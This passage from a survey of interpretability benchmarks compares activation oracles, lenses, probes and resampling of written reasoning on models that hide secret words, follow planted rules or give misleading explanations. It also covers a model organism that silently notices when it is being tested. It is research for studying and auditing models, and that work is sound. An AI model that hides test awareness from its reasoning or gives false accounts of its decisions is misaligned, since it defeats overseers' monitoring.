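Bauer and colleagues consider the first task particularly promising. The tool receives activations from identical tokens, so it can't succeed by reading those tokens alone. But the earlier text does differ, and the activations carry information about it, so a tool could pass by recovering that text without finding any reasoning.

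The interrupted exam question is also well designed. Its known answer is the one the model would give at that moment, right or wrong, so a tool that solves the question itself will fail whenever the model would answer wrongly. The persona task is less clear, because Bauer and colleagues describe it as asking about the system prompt in use, whereas Karvonen and colleagues, whose task they reuse, fine-tuned the model on the facts. A tool might recover a system prompt from the activations, but it can't recover fine-tuned facts from a prompt that omits them.

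For yes-or-no tasks, the researchers recommend AUC, and for open answers they use language-model judges, which they admit are noisy. They adjust the scores for chance before combining them. They then compared the original oracle for Qwen3-8B with several modified versions:

| Version | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original recipe | 0.244 |
| Only the web text replaced with the model's own written reasoning | 0.274 |
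| Only the question set replaced | 0.310 |
| All changes, including activations from five layers and a stronger injection | 0.435 |

The new question set made the largest single difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each question by splitting a passage of written reasoning in two and asking about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Benchmark designers could write test items the same way, provided they check that a model given only the text fails to answer them.

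Although the score nearly doubled, Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability "marginal" and the gains in ease of use substantial. The abstract of the workshop version of *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes the improvements in invention and vagueness as "modest but significant". The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The score for avoiding invention, adjusted because more specific answers give an oracle more chances to be wrong, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Oracles trained on narrow tasks about written reasoning matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

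The number of activations also affects an oracle's score. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The score of 2.10 beat a black-box baseline in which Qwen3-8B answered the same question from the full text. An oracle can also recover more of the text from more activations, but that alone shouldn't let it beat a baseline that reads the full text, unless its training has made it better at answering such questions.

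A stricter control is to train a second model on the same questions, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the second model did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider the run strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still help establish what a particular activation contains, but it would be no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

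### Secrets that the prompt does not contain

Researchers can use fine-tuning to put the answer in a model's weights instead of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that others had trained to hide a secret word, the user's gender or an encoded instruction. The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It scored 59% on the encoded instruction, compared with 52% for the best such method. It also beat these methods on gender, but it matched or beat the best black-box baseline on only two of the three secrets.

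In a fourth test, an auditing agent had to discover what kind of bad advice each model had learned to give. The agent averaged 2 out of 5 with the oracle, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the advice, such as risky investments. Most of the models gave bad advice on only one subject, so it is unclear whether a higher score was possible.

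PersonaQA tests text inversion more directly. The researchers fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, prompted them with only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food or sport. Recovering the prompt would not reveal the answer, because the prompt contains only the name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

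Those scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the information was in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so the facts may not have been reliably available when the model processed the name.

Scores on secret words also vary widely. The 21% comes from Gemma-2-9B models fine-tuned on data that was 90% ordinary chat, to avoid leaving an obvious trace of the secret. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% on their version of the task. Bersia and Gaintseva report 94% for an ordinary oracle on Qwen3-8B models that had trained only on hinting games, with five possible words. These differences reflect how each team hid the word as much as how well the oracles read it.

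### Oracles that stop reporting a word

Bersia and Gaintseva asked whether training an oracle on a suspect model's own activations would make it better at reading that model. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book", then trained an oracle on each version. On the models trained only to play the hinting game, the oracles recovered the secret word at these rates:

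| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became particularly bad at finding "leaf", but it could often still find "moon". On models hiding both words, the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. A plausible reason is that "leaf" was present throughout the leaf oracle's training but never helped it answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore the word.

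The activations still contained the word, since the ordinary oracle could read it from the same models. The researchers also looked for the word inside the oracles that failed. On hints, a linear probe on the leaf oracle's late activations identified with 93% accuracy which of the five secrets the oracle was reading, compared with 20% by chance. But when they applied the logit lens to those activations, "leaf" had a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 in the ordinary oracle.

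The probe result is weaker than it looks because the secrets came from a small number of fine-tuned models, and examples from the same model appeared in both the training and test data. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their probes on the original activations might have recognised individual models instead of concepts, and the same could be true of the probes inside the oracles. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from some of its layers gives better evidence. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, which suggests that the fine-tuning had changed how the oracle reported the word without destroying the information.

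Two conditions in the study help distinguish reading a secret from guessing it. In one, every model's reply was a fixed neutral phrase such as "I understand", so the text contained no hint. The ordinary oracle still recovered the secret well when the models had learned to cooperate. In the other, the models answered unrelated questions such as 15 times 27. The study interprets success here as a sign of guessing or invention in one place and as a lasting trace of the secret in another. Both explanations are possible, so this condition is a doubtful test for false alarms, and a model that never had a secret would provide a clearer one.

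The blind spot may not affect every free-text tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started an NLA from a model with a planted hidden objective, and its descriptions still mentioned that objective. But because some oracles do have the blind spot, benchmarks can't treat an oracle's failure to report a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

Repeating the question gives only limited protection against wrong answers. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold, so the oracle gave a correct answer in about 18% of all cases. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, and Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles were often confident in the wrong word.

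### Yes-or-no questions, forced choices and open answers

The form of the question determines what a correct answer can establish:

| Form | Example | Score from guessing | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Is the model thinking of Italy?" | AUC of 0.5 | The tool separates cases with the concept from cases without it |
| Forced choice | "Is it thinking of Italy or Japan?" | 50% | The tool can tell which of the two fits better |
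| Open | "What is the model thinking of?" | Close to 0 | The tool can name the concept unaided |

Yes-or-no questions are easy to grade, but oracles are often biased toward one answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* found that oracles did little better than chance at detecting sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues re-examined this finding and showed that, on one such task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 because it tended to answer "No" to everything. When they compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUC was 0.83, which means the oracle distinguished the cases fairly well but its threshold was in the wrong place.

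The wording of a question also affects the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rephrasings moved their own oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. A question that names Italy can also help the tool guess the answer. A high AUC on such questions shows about as much as a good linear probe does.

Forced choices allow a similar comparison. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool called StateWitness that detects deception from the difference between the scores of two opposed answers, $c$ and $\neg c$:

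$$m=\log P(c)-\log P(\neg c).$$

A constant bias toward one answer shifts every $m$ equally and leaves the AUC unchanged. But when the question names two countries, the tool must choose one even if neither is part of the model's reasoning. A benchmark can detect this by including such cases and checking that $m$ stays near zero.

Open questions come closest to how people would use these tools on an unfamiliar model. A correct answer such as "Italy" is very unlikely to be a blind guess, although it can still come from text inversion. An NLA takes no question at all. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply. The researchers later found faulty training data that explained the behaviour. A missing concept means less in an open description than in an answer to a direct question, because the tool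 may have had the information but described something else.

### Lenses and free-text tools on the same models

Few studies directly compare free-text tools with other methods. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the earlier methods that found 4% of secret words and scored 52% on encoded instructions were both based on the logit lens. The oracle, which answers in free text, did better on both tasks, and by a wide margin on secret words. But the test compared whole procedures. The lens methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each task, while the researchers asked the oracle whichever of two questions had worked better on separate validation prompts.

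Bersia and Gaintseva applied a probe, the logit lens and an oracle to the same secret-word models. Applied directly, the logit lens mostly showed features common to all replies, so they averaged the activations over many replies and subtracted the original model's average. The secret word then ranked high when a cooperative model gave hints. In the same condition, the ordinary oracle named the word 93% of the time. When models refused to give hints or answered unrelated questions, the lens sometimes did no better than with shuffled labels, while the probe stayed above 98%. The three scores aren't a fair ranking of the tools, because the lens benefited from averaging and access to the original model, and the probe benefited from labels.

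None of these comparisons uses the six sets of prompts on which the J-lens did best. Running an oracle on them would be easy, but a high score would be hard to interpret, because the oracle is a copy of the model and can work out the spider, the sum or the rhyme itself from text it recovers.

Changing the activation while leaving the text alone would be more informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* does this by injecting directions for 58 concepts into layer 12 at different strengths. If the text is about spiders and the injected concept is "ocean", a tool that relies on text inversion should still report spiders. A comparison with lenses would need directions obtained without any lens, since injecting a J-lens vector for "ocean" would make the J-lens show "ocean" almost by definition. Even then, the test would measure how well each tool detects a concept that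 researchers inserted, which may be easier to find than one the model computed itself.

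## Models trained to contain a known rule or circuit

Researchers can train a model to compute a concept instead of injecting the concept into its activations. This produces a model organism with the known answer in its weights, like the models that hide a secret word. Training the model this way removes most of the doubt that remains with prompts like the boot question, because researchers choose what the model computes and can check that its output depends on that computation.

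### InterpBench: a network built around a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, built 86 small transformers that carry out known algorithms, because they wanted a better answer key than circuits found by hand. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 small form the circuit that picks "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside that circuit affected the answer more than some inside it.

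Of the 86 models, 85 are based on short programs in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. The compiler Tracr turns each program into transformer weights, so each step has a known location. For example, a program might compute what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One component marks each "x", and another averages the marks.

Compiled transformers make poor test cases because most of their weights and activations are zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore used each one as a template for training a new network to run the same program. They assigned each step of the program to one component of the new network, as in the template. They also gave the network more attention heads than the program needs, so some components had no assigned step.

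Training then repeats three operations on pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$:

1. Pick a step $V$ of the program. In both the program $\mathcal H$ and the network $\mathcal N$, replace its value on the base with its value on the source, which is an interchange intervention. Penalise the network if the two outputs differ.
2. Pick a component $U$ with no assigned step and replace its activation in the same way. Penalise the network if its output moves away from $y_b$, the correct answer for the base.
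3. Run the network on the base without any replacement, and penalise a wrong answer.

Writing $\Pi(V)$ for the component assigned to step $V$, the three penalties are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_1&=\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\ \mathcal N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big),\\
L_2&=\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathcal N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big),\\
L_3&=\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathcal N(b)\big).
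\end{aligned}$$

An older method used only $L_1$ and $L_3$. Gupta and colleagues added $L_2$ because the older method never makes replacements in the unassigned components, so those components can end up doing part of the computation. In their example, a network should compute $3x+2$ with one of its three components. The network can answer perfectly and respond correctly to every replacement in that component while the other two still influence the output.

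The researchers trained the 16 main models until they passed both kinds of replacement on every validation example. After training, replacing an unassigned component's activation almost never changed the answer. The same was true when the replacement was the component's average activation, but not when it was zero. In one model, zeroing changed the answer at least 75% of the time for half of the unassigned components. This is probably because $L_2$ allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

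The trained networks resemble ordinary networks more than the compiled ones do. In the plotted example, their weights have nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained only to give the right answers. When the researchers removed the components that a circuit-discovery method had rejected, accuracy also fell in a pattern closer to that of ordinary networks.

### Scoring methods against a known circuit

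A circuit-discovery method gives each connection between components a score, and the benchmark uses AUC to measure how well the scores separate the true circuit's connections from the rest. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models:

| Method | How it scores connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections one by one, working back from the output | Best, together with EAP-IG |
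| EAP-IG | Estimates each effect from gradients averaged along a path | Statistically indistinguishable from ACDC |
| Subnetwork Probing on connections | Learns which connections it can mask | Close third |
| Subnetwork Probing on components | Learns which components it can mask | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| EAP | Estimates each effect from a single gradient | Poor |

Earlier tests, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing when scored on components. With the known circuits, a randomly chosen ACDC score was better than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time, a highly significant difference.

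However, the ranking may partly reflect how the researchers trained the models. They found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks performed perfectly. That could explain why plain EAP and Subnetwork Probing, which both rely on gradients, did badly. A method could then rank low on InterpBench because of a property that ordinary models don't have.

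InterpBench is now two years old, and its tasks are simple by current standards, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the hand-crafted circuits. Researchers still use it because exact circuits for larger models don't exist. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), Yin, Wei and colleagues used it to test a method that finds connections by regression on recorded activations, without interventions. They report that the method recovered the known circuits about as accurately as the best intervention-based methods, with much less computation.

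In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 more programs and kept the eight that passed their checks. They then trained a graph neural network on some of the known circuits to predict unseen ones. Its median AUC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, slightly below EAP-IG's.

That result makes the problem look closer to solved than it is, because a true circuit typically contained only 5.7% of a model's connections. When the graph network could keep no more connections than the true circuit had, roughly half of the connections it chose were wrong (median precision 0.534), and it missed about half of the right ones (median recall 0.462). Knowing the true circuits also didn't settle which method was best, because the ranking changed with the way Tan and colleagues drew the curve behind the AUC. EAP-IG had the highest median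 AUC when they used ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC did when they used every available cut-off.

### Pando: a hidden rule in a language model

InterpBench's networks each perform one small algorithm and can't explain their answers in words. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in a chat model, which can be asked to explain its answers. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a decision tree.

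The three scenarios are about breaking a safety policy, buying a car and choosing a film. Each input lists ten fields, which in the safety policy scenario include the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and an estimate of risk. For each model, the researchers generated a new decision tree as its rule, testing between one and four of the fields. One example rule gives the answer "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples in about a thousand different wordings, and kept only models that followed their assigned rule more than 95% of the time.

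They also controlled what each model says about its decisions:

| Condition | What the model learned to write | What "yes, because" brings out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Only yes or no | Usually nothing, or an invented reason |
| Faithful | The answer and the true reason | The fields and thresholds it uses |
| Misleading | The answer and a false reason | Confident claims about fields it does not use |

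The test is to predict a fine-tuned model's decisions. One language model, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers and writes a rule. Another, GPT-4.1, applies the rule to 90 new inputs. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also sees the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten inputs. Everything else stays the same, so any difference in accuracy should come from the tool's output.

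The tools included the logit lens and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Circuit tracing followed chains of influence through the network. Gradient attribution measured how much small changes to each field's input would shift the score for "yes" relative to "no". RelP is a refined form of gradient attribution.

### Why a tool has to beat the black-box baseline

For models trained without explanations, predictions made with the logit lens's output were right 74.6% of the time. Predictions made from the ten examples alone were right 75.0% of the time, so the lens's output did not improve accuracy. The 74.6% is therefore not evidence that the lens revealed the rule, even though guessing would be right only about half the time.

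This is why a test of reading tools needs a black-box baseline, meaning a method that sees only inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues state the point as a theorem. Let $E$ stand for everything known without the tool, namely the ten examples, the model's own explanation and a new input. Let $T$ be the tool's output and $Y$ the model's decision on the new input. If $A$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets, the tool's benefit has an upper limit:

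$$A(E,T)-A(E)\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;T\mid E)}{2}}.$$

Here $I$, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision beyond the examples, explanation and new input. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise the best accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If $I$ is zero, the tool can't improve accuracy, even if its output looks sensible.

Real predictors fall short of the best possible accuracy, so a tool could still help one by presenting familiar information more clearly. For that reason, the strength of the baseline matters too. These are the average accuracies in per cent, each with a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way:

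| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

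Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any tool when their explanations were truthful. Otherwise, RelP worked best, and plain gradients also worked better than the examples alone. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

The last row shows the score of a program that doesn't use the model's internals. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. On models with misleading explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program has the advantage of assuming that the rule is a tree, but its score suggests that GPT-5.1 wasn't getting everything it could from the examples. Some of RelP's gain might therefore be possible without using internals.

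RelP has a clearer lead at identifying which fields the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that the rule uses with the share of the rule's fields that were named. On models without explanations, RelP reached 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree search and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with the examples alone. RelP's lead is smaller in accuracy because predicting the answer takes more than knowing the fields. A tree that tests four fields has 15 decision points, each with its own condition, and at that depth every method's accuracy was between 57% and 61%.

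A tool's measured benefit also depends partly on how much evidence the baseline receives. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy over the examples alone grew to about ten points on models with no explanations or misleading ones.

### What the other tools were reading

The prompt names all ten fields, so a lens that shows "logging" may only be repeating the input. To find out what the tools responded to, Zhong and colleagues calculated each tool's score for each field on 80 car-purchase models. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field itself and how much came from whether the model's rule used that field.

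For the logit lens, a field's identity explained 47% of the variation, and its role in the rule explained another 2%. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%. So the logit lens scored some fields high and others low largely regardless of which rule the model had learned. In the six sets of prompts used to test the J-lens, the known concept must be absent from the prompt, which prevents this kind of false success. Pando instead tests which of several concepts in the prompt the model is using.

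The researchers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the procedure. After 78 attempts, its best version beat RelP by only one or two points of accuracy and used no fundamentally new source of information.

The table's ranking of tools may not hold in general, for two reasons. First, the fields line up closely with particular tokens in the prompt, so adding up gradients over a field's tokens is an easy way to measure its importance. In a real audit, the deciding factor may be something the text only implies, with no tokens of its own, so the gradient methods are less likely to succeed. Second, the team did not adapt the logit lens, SAEs or circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the cost. Fine-tuning may have encoded the rule in directions that tools made for the original Gemma don't cover, so these tools may have failed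 partly because they didn't match the models. Auditors often have the same problem, since they rarely have an SAE trained on exactly the model they are examining.

### A marker for unspoken recognition of tests

Pando's rules stay fixed for each model, but many of the things people want to detect vary from prompt to prompt, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Counting how often models mention this in their reasoning can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each interaction whether the interaction had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% compared with 12.5%), but mentioned being tested less often without being asked (2.3% compared with 11.0%).

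*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to show when it believed it was being tested. The training used more than 160,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe this. Further training on edited transcripts taught the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep adding the sign. The interpretability tools had to predict the sign from activations that came before it. All the tools came from the original Qwen, so none had been trained on the sign's meaning.

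The table gives the AUC of the best version of each tool just before the model starts to reason:

| Benchmark | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | **0.661** | **0.717** | **0.632** |

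No tool worked on all four benchmarks, and the scores in the table are probably too high because the best version of each tool was selected on the same benchmarks. The researchers tried ten probes, 22 ways of reading the J-lens and 18 ways of querying the oracle, and the table shows only the best of each. When they selected the best result in the same way for the original Qwen, which had no oracle training, its median was 0.580, so the training added little.

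BBH also shows why a black-box baseline is necessary. Its prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, higher than any tool in the table. A tool could score well on BBH by detecting only the format of the question.

The answer key also has a weakness, because a missing sign is poor evidence that the model hasn't recognised a test. When the model was told in the system prompt that it was being tested, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, up from 5.0%. When it was told that it was not being tested, the rate was below 1% on every benchmark reported. But on one set of agent tasks, the sign appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the model had been told it was being tested.

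This may matter on Triggers, where all the tools were near chance. In 27% of responses there, the original Qwen said the request seemed designed to test it, but the trained model added the sign in only 4.8%. Across all the benchmarks, the sign appeared with cues that the prompt was an exam question, not with cues that someone was probing the model's behaviour. If the trained model still notices cues that it is being probed, a tool that correctly detects this will be marked wrong.

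A forum commenter has reported a smaller test of the J-lens, with criteria registered in advance. It used a model organism that silently follows hints and a public lens for Qwen2.5-7B. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746, apparently an AUC, and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set. On prompts without hints, which kept the labels of their hinted versions, the lens scored 0.591. The interval given for this score, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5, although the commenter treats the score as chance. The lens may have been picking up something about the questions themselves. Like the other results, this informal one suggests that a moderate score means little until it has been compared with the score of a method that uses only the text.

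### Whether planted structure is easier or harder to find

The main objection to all of these benchmarks is that planting a rule changes the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured some of these changes in *How to train your model organism*. They took the rules from 80 of Pando's car-scenario models and trained them into the original Gemma using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to prefer one answer to another. Pando had used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers.

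Pando's own models kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking written reasoning. DPO significantly improved both scores. The damage also affects the black-box baseline. When Wang and colleagues asked one of Pando's models to explain its decision, it gave no reason, whereas an intact model might have revealed something about how it decided. A tool could then appear to beat the baseline because training had weakened the baseline.

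The damage may also have made the logit lens less effective. The lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most under retraining. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from another suite, built on OLMo-2-1B. Organisms that did better on general-knowledge questions tended to have planted quirks that were easier to read with the logit lens, with a correlation of 0.76. These results suggest that damage to the models partly explains Pando's negative finding for the logit lens, although they don't show that the lens would have beaten the baseline on intact models.

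Planting a rule can also make it easier to find. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces of its subject in the model's activations, even on unrelated text, so a tool can identify the subject without finding the computation that carries out the rule. Some of the OLMo model organisms trained on invented documents had such traces.

The direction varies even within one set of models. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give biased answers to medical questions, then read them with the J-lens. The lens showed more words related to race bias in organisms that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but fewer words related to gender bias in those that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). All of this evidence is correlational, and no simple correction could turn a score on organisms into a score on ordinary models.

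Both benchmark teams have replied to the objection. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover a circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results on leading language models. Zhong and colleagues call their negative results a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. These replies are persuasive when the benchmark is easier than the real problem. Pando's rules use at most four fields, all named in the prompt, so a tool that can't identify those fields shouldn't be trusted to find a hidden motive unless there is a good explanation for the failure.

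But the argument doesn't cover failures that the training itself may have caused. The tiny gradients in InterpBench and the lost abilities in Pando's models could each make a tool fail on a planted structure even if it would succeed on a natural one. A failure is therefore stronger evidence against a tool when the organism has kept its general abilities and another method finds the planted structure. Pando meets the second condition, since RelP picked out the fields that the logit lens missed. The evaluation-awareness organism kept most of its abilities, but no tool reliably predicted its sign, so the failure could be due to the tools or the sign.

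Researchers can reduce the damage by mixing the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

Setting $q=1$ gives the fully trained organism, and $q=0$ gives the original model. For one organism with an age bias, Wang and colleagues lowered $q$ to 0.8 without weakening the bias, and the organism's medical accuracy and written reasoning moved closer to the original model's. They warn that their measures are only proxies for realism, and that an organism tuned to score well on them could still be unrealistic in ways the measures don't capture.

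## Labels taken from repeated sampling of written reasoning

Training a model organism gives researchers a known answer but also changes the model. When a model reasons in writing, researchers can get labels without changing it by running it many times from the same point in its reasoning.

The boot prompt has one hidden word that the model must find in a single pass. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences, called its chain of thought, before it answers. The useful questions are therefore about the reasoning as a whole rather than any single word, such as whether the model has settled on an answer or whether a hint influenced its answer.

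Another language model can often answer such questions by reading the text. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* reports that language models have saturated the existing monitoring benchmarks this way, so a better tool cannot show an advantage on them. But the text can omit important influences on the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the patient's sex strongly influenced the model's answers on a difficult medical diagnosis task, yet the model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning. Sampling many answers reveals such an effect even when no single piece of reasoning does.

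In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) built nine tasks to reward methods that find more than a reader of the text would. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* presents an earlier version with five tasks.

### Four criteria for a task

Ivanova and colleagues want tasks to meet four criteria. The tractability example in the table is invented, and the others are theirs.

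| Criterion | Requirement | A task that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Someone else could regenerate the labels and get nearly the same ones | Predicting whether a "random" number will be 50 or below, with a label from one rollout |
| Nontrivial | A language model can't solve the task by reading the text | Counting how often "strawberry" appears in the reasoning |
| Tractable | A perfect method could solve the task | Guessing which of two equally likely answers the next rollout will give |
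| Free from confounders | No irrelevant feature gives the label away | Predicting when reasoning will end, if the longer texts are usually the ones about to end |

The nontrivial criterion applies to general methods. A task that a specially trained probe solves perfectly can still help researchers develop a method that needs no task-specific training. Even the strawberry task is useful, since a good Activation Oracle should be able to count the word from activations alone.

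Making a task less trivial can also make it less tractable. When every method fails, we can't tell from the scores whether the task is hard or impossible. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own task of spotting unusual answers, where most methods score close to chance.

Text inversion, which means recovering the input text from activations, can also be a confounder. If a task hides the beginning of the reasoning and asks about it, a probe on the later activations has an unfair advantage over a text reader, which has no access to the hidden part.

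### Why one rollout is a poor label

Suppose a user asks a model for a random number from 1 to 100, and a method has to predict, from the reasoning so far, whether the number will be 50 or below. The model samples its words at random, so the same reasoning could lead to 10, 37 or 86. If the model has a 60% chance of giving a low number, a method that detects this lean perfectly will still disagree with a label based on one sampled number 40% of the time. One number is therefore weak evidence of the model's state when the method read it.

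The remedy is to fix the text up to that point, called the prefix, and sample $N$ rollouts from it. The share with a given outcome estimates its probability:

$$\hat p=\frac{\text{rollouts with the outcome}}{N},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

Take two invented prefixes, each with 50 rollouts:

| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts giving the answer "B" | 46 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
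| Estimated probability | 92% | 54% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81–97% | 40–67% |
| Label if the rule requires 45 of 50 | Reliably answers "B" | None, so the benchmark drops the prefix |

With one rollout from each prefix, the chance that both produce "B" and get the same label is about 50% ($0.92\times0.54\approx0.50$). Fifty rollouts from each clearly distinguish the two.

Ivanova and colleagues use the 45-of-50 rule to label whether a model is about to stop reasoning. The rule lets few doubtful cases through, since a prefix with a true probability of 80% would pass only about 5% of the time. But because the rule drops the mixed cases, the test can't show whether a method can distinguish 54% from 70%.

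The idea of resampling is credited to two earlier studies. *Thought Anchors* (2025) sampled 100 rollouts at each sentence and compared the distributions of answers to find the sentences that mattered. A model often regenerates an idea after researchers remove it, so *Thought Branches* (2025) also measured a sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never came back.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used 50 rollouts per step to measure how much each step of reasoning changed the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer:

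$$\text{advantage}=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{text including the step})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{text before the step}).$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences suggesting it might have made an error, and they look equally important on the page. The probability didn't change after the first, but it rose from about 52% to about 94% after the second, which questioned the coordinates of a particular point.

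These labels are estimates, so some of the apparent changes are noise. When the true probability stays at 50%, two estimates from 50 rollouts each will differ by ten percentage points or more roughly a third of the time. Testing each step separately would produce many false alarms in reasoning with hundreds of steps, so Du and colleagues looked for lasting shifts instead. They also calculated a noise ceiling by scoring estimates from half the rollouts against labels from the other half or from the full set. Even the true probabilities would not score 100% against noisy labels, so the ceiling is a fairer standard.

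Among language models that read the text, the best one not trained on the labels scored about a ninth of the ceiling on familiar datasets. Models trained on the labels reached roughly half the ceiling when the final answer was wrong, but only 10 to 20% of it when the answer was right. This may be partly because, when the answer is wrong, the decisive step is often the one that states it.

### The nine tasks

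Eight of the tasks use the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. The self-deletion task uses Gemma 3 27B, which isn't a reasoning model but writes similar text in its replies.

| Task | What a method must determine | Source of the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Whether the model is about to end its reasoning | 50 rollouts: at least 45 end within 20 to 60 tokens, or at least 45 run past 200 |
| Self-deletion | Whether Gemma will use a shutdown command in its next reply | 30 rollouts: the command appears in at least 80%, or in at most 20% |
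| Follow-up question | Whether a piece of reasoning raises or lowers the confidence that the model later reports | 15 conversations with that reasoning, compared with 100 ordinary ones |
| User's opinion | Whether the model agrees because the user stated a view | 50 rollouts with the view and 50 without |
| Professor's hint | Whether the model follows a hint attributed to a Stanford professor | 50 rollouts with the hint and 50 without |
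| Unusual answer | Whether an answer is the model's common or rare one | At least 200 rollouts |
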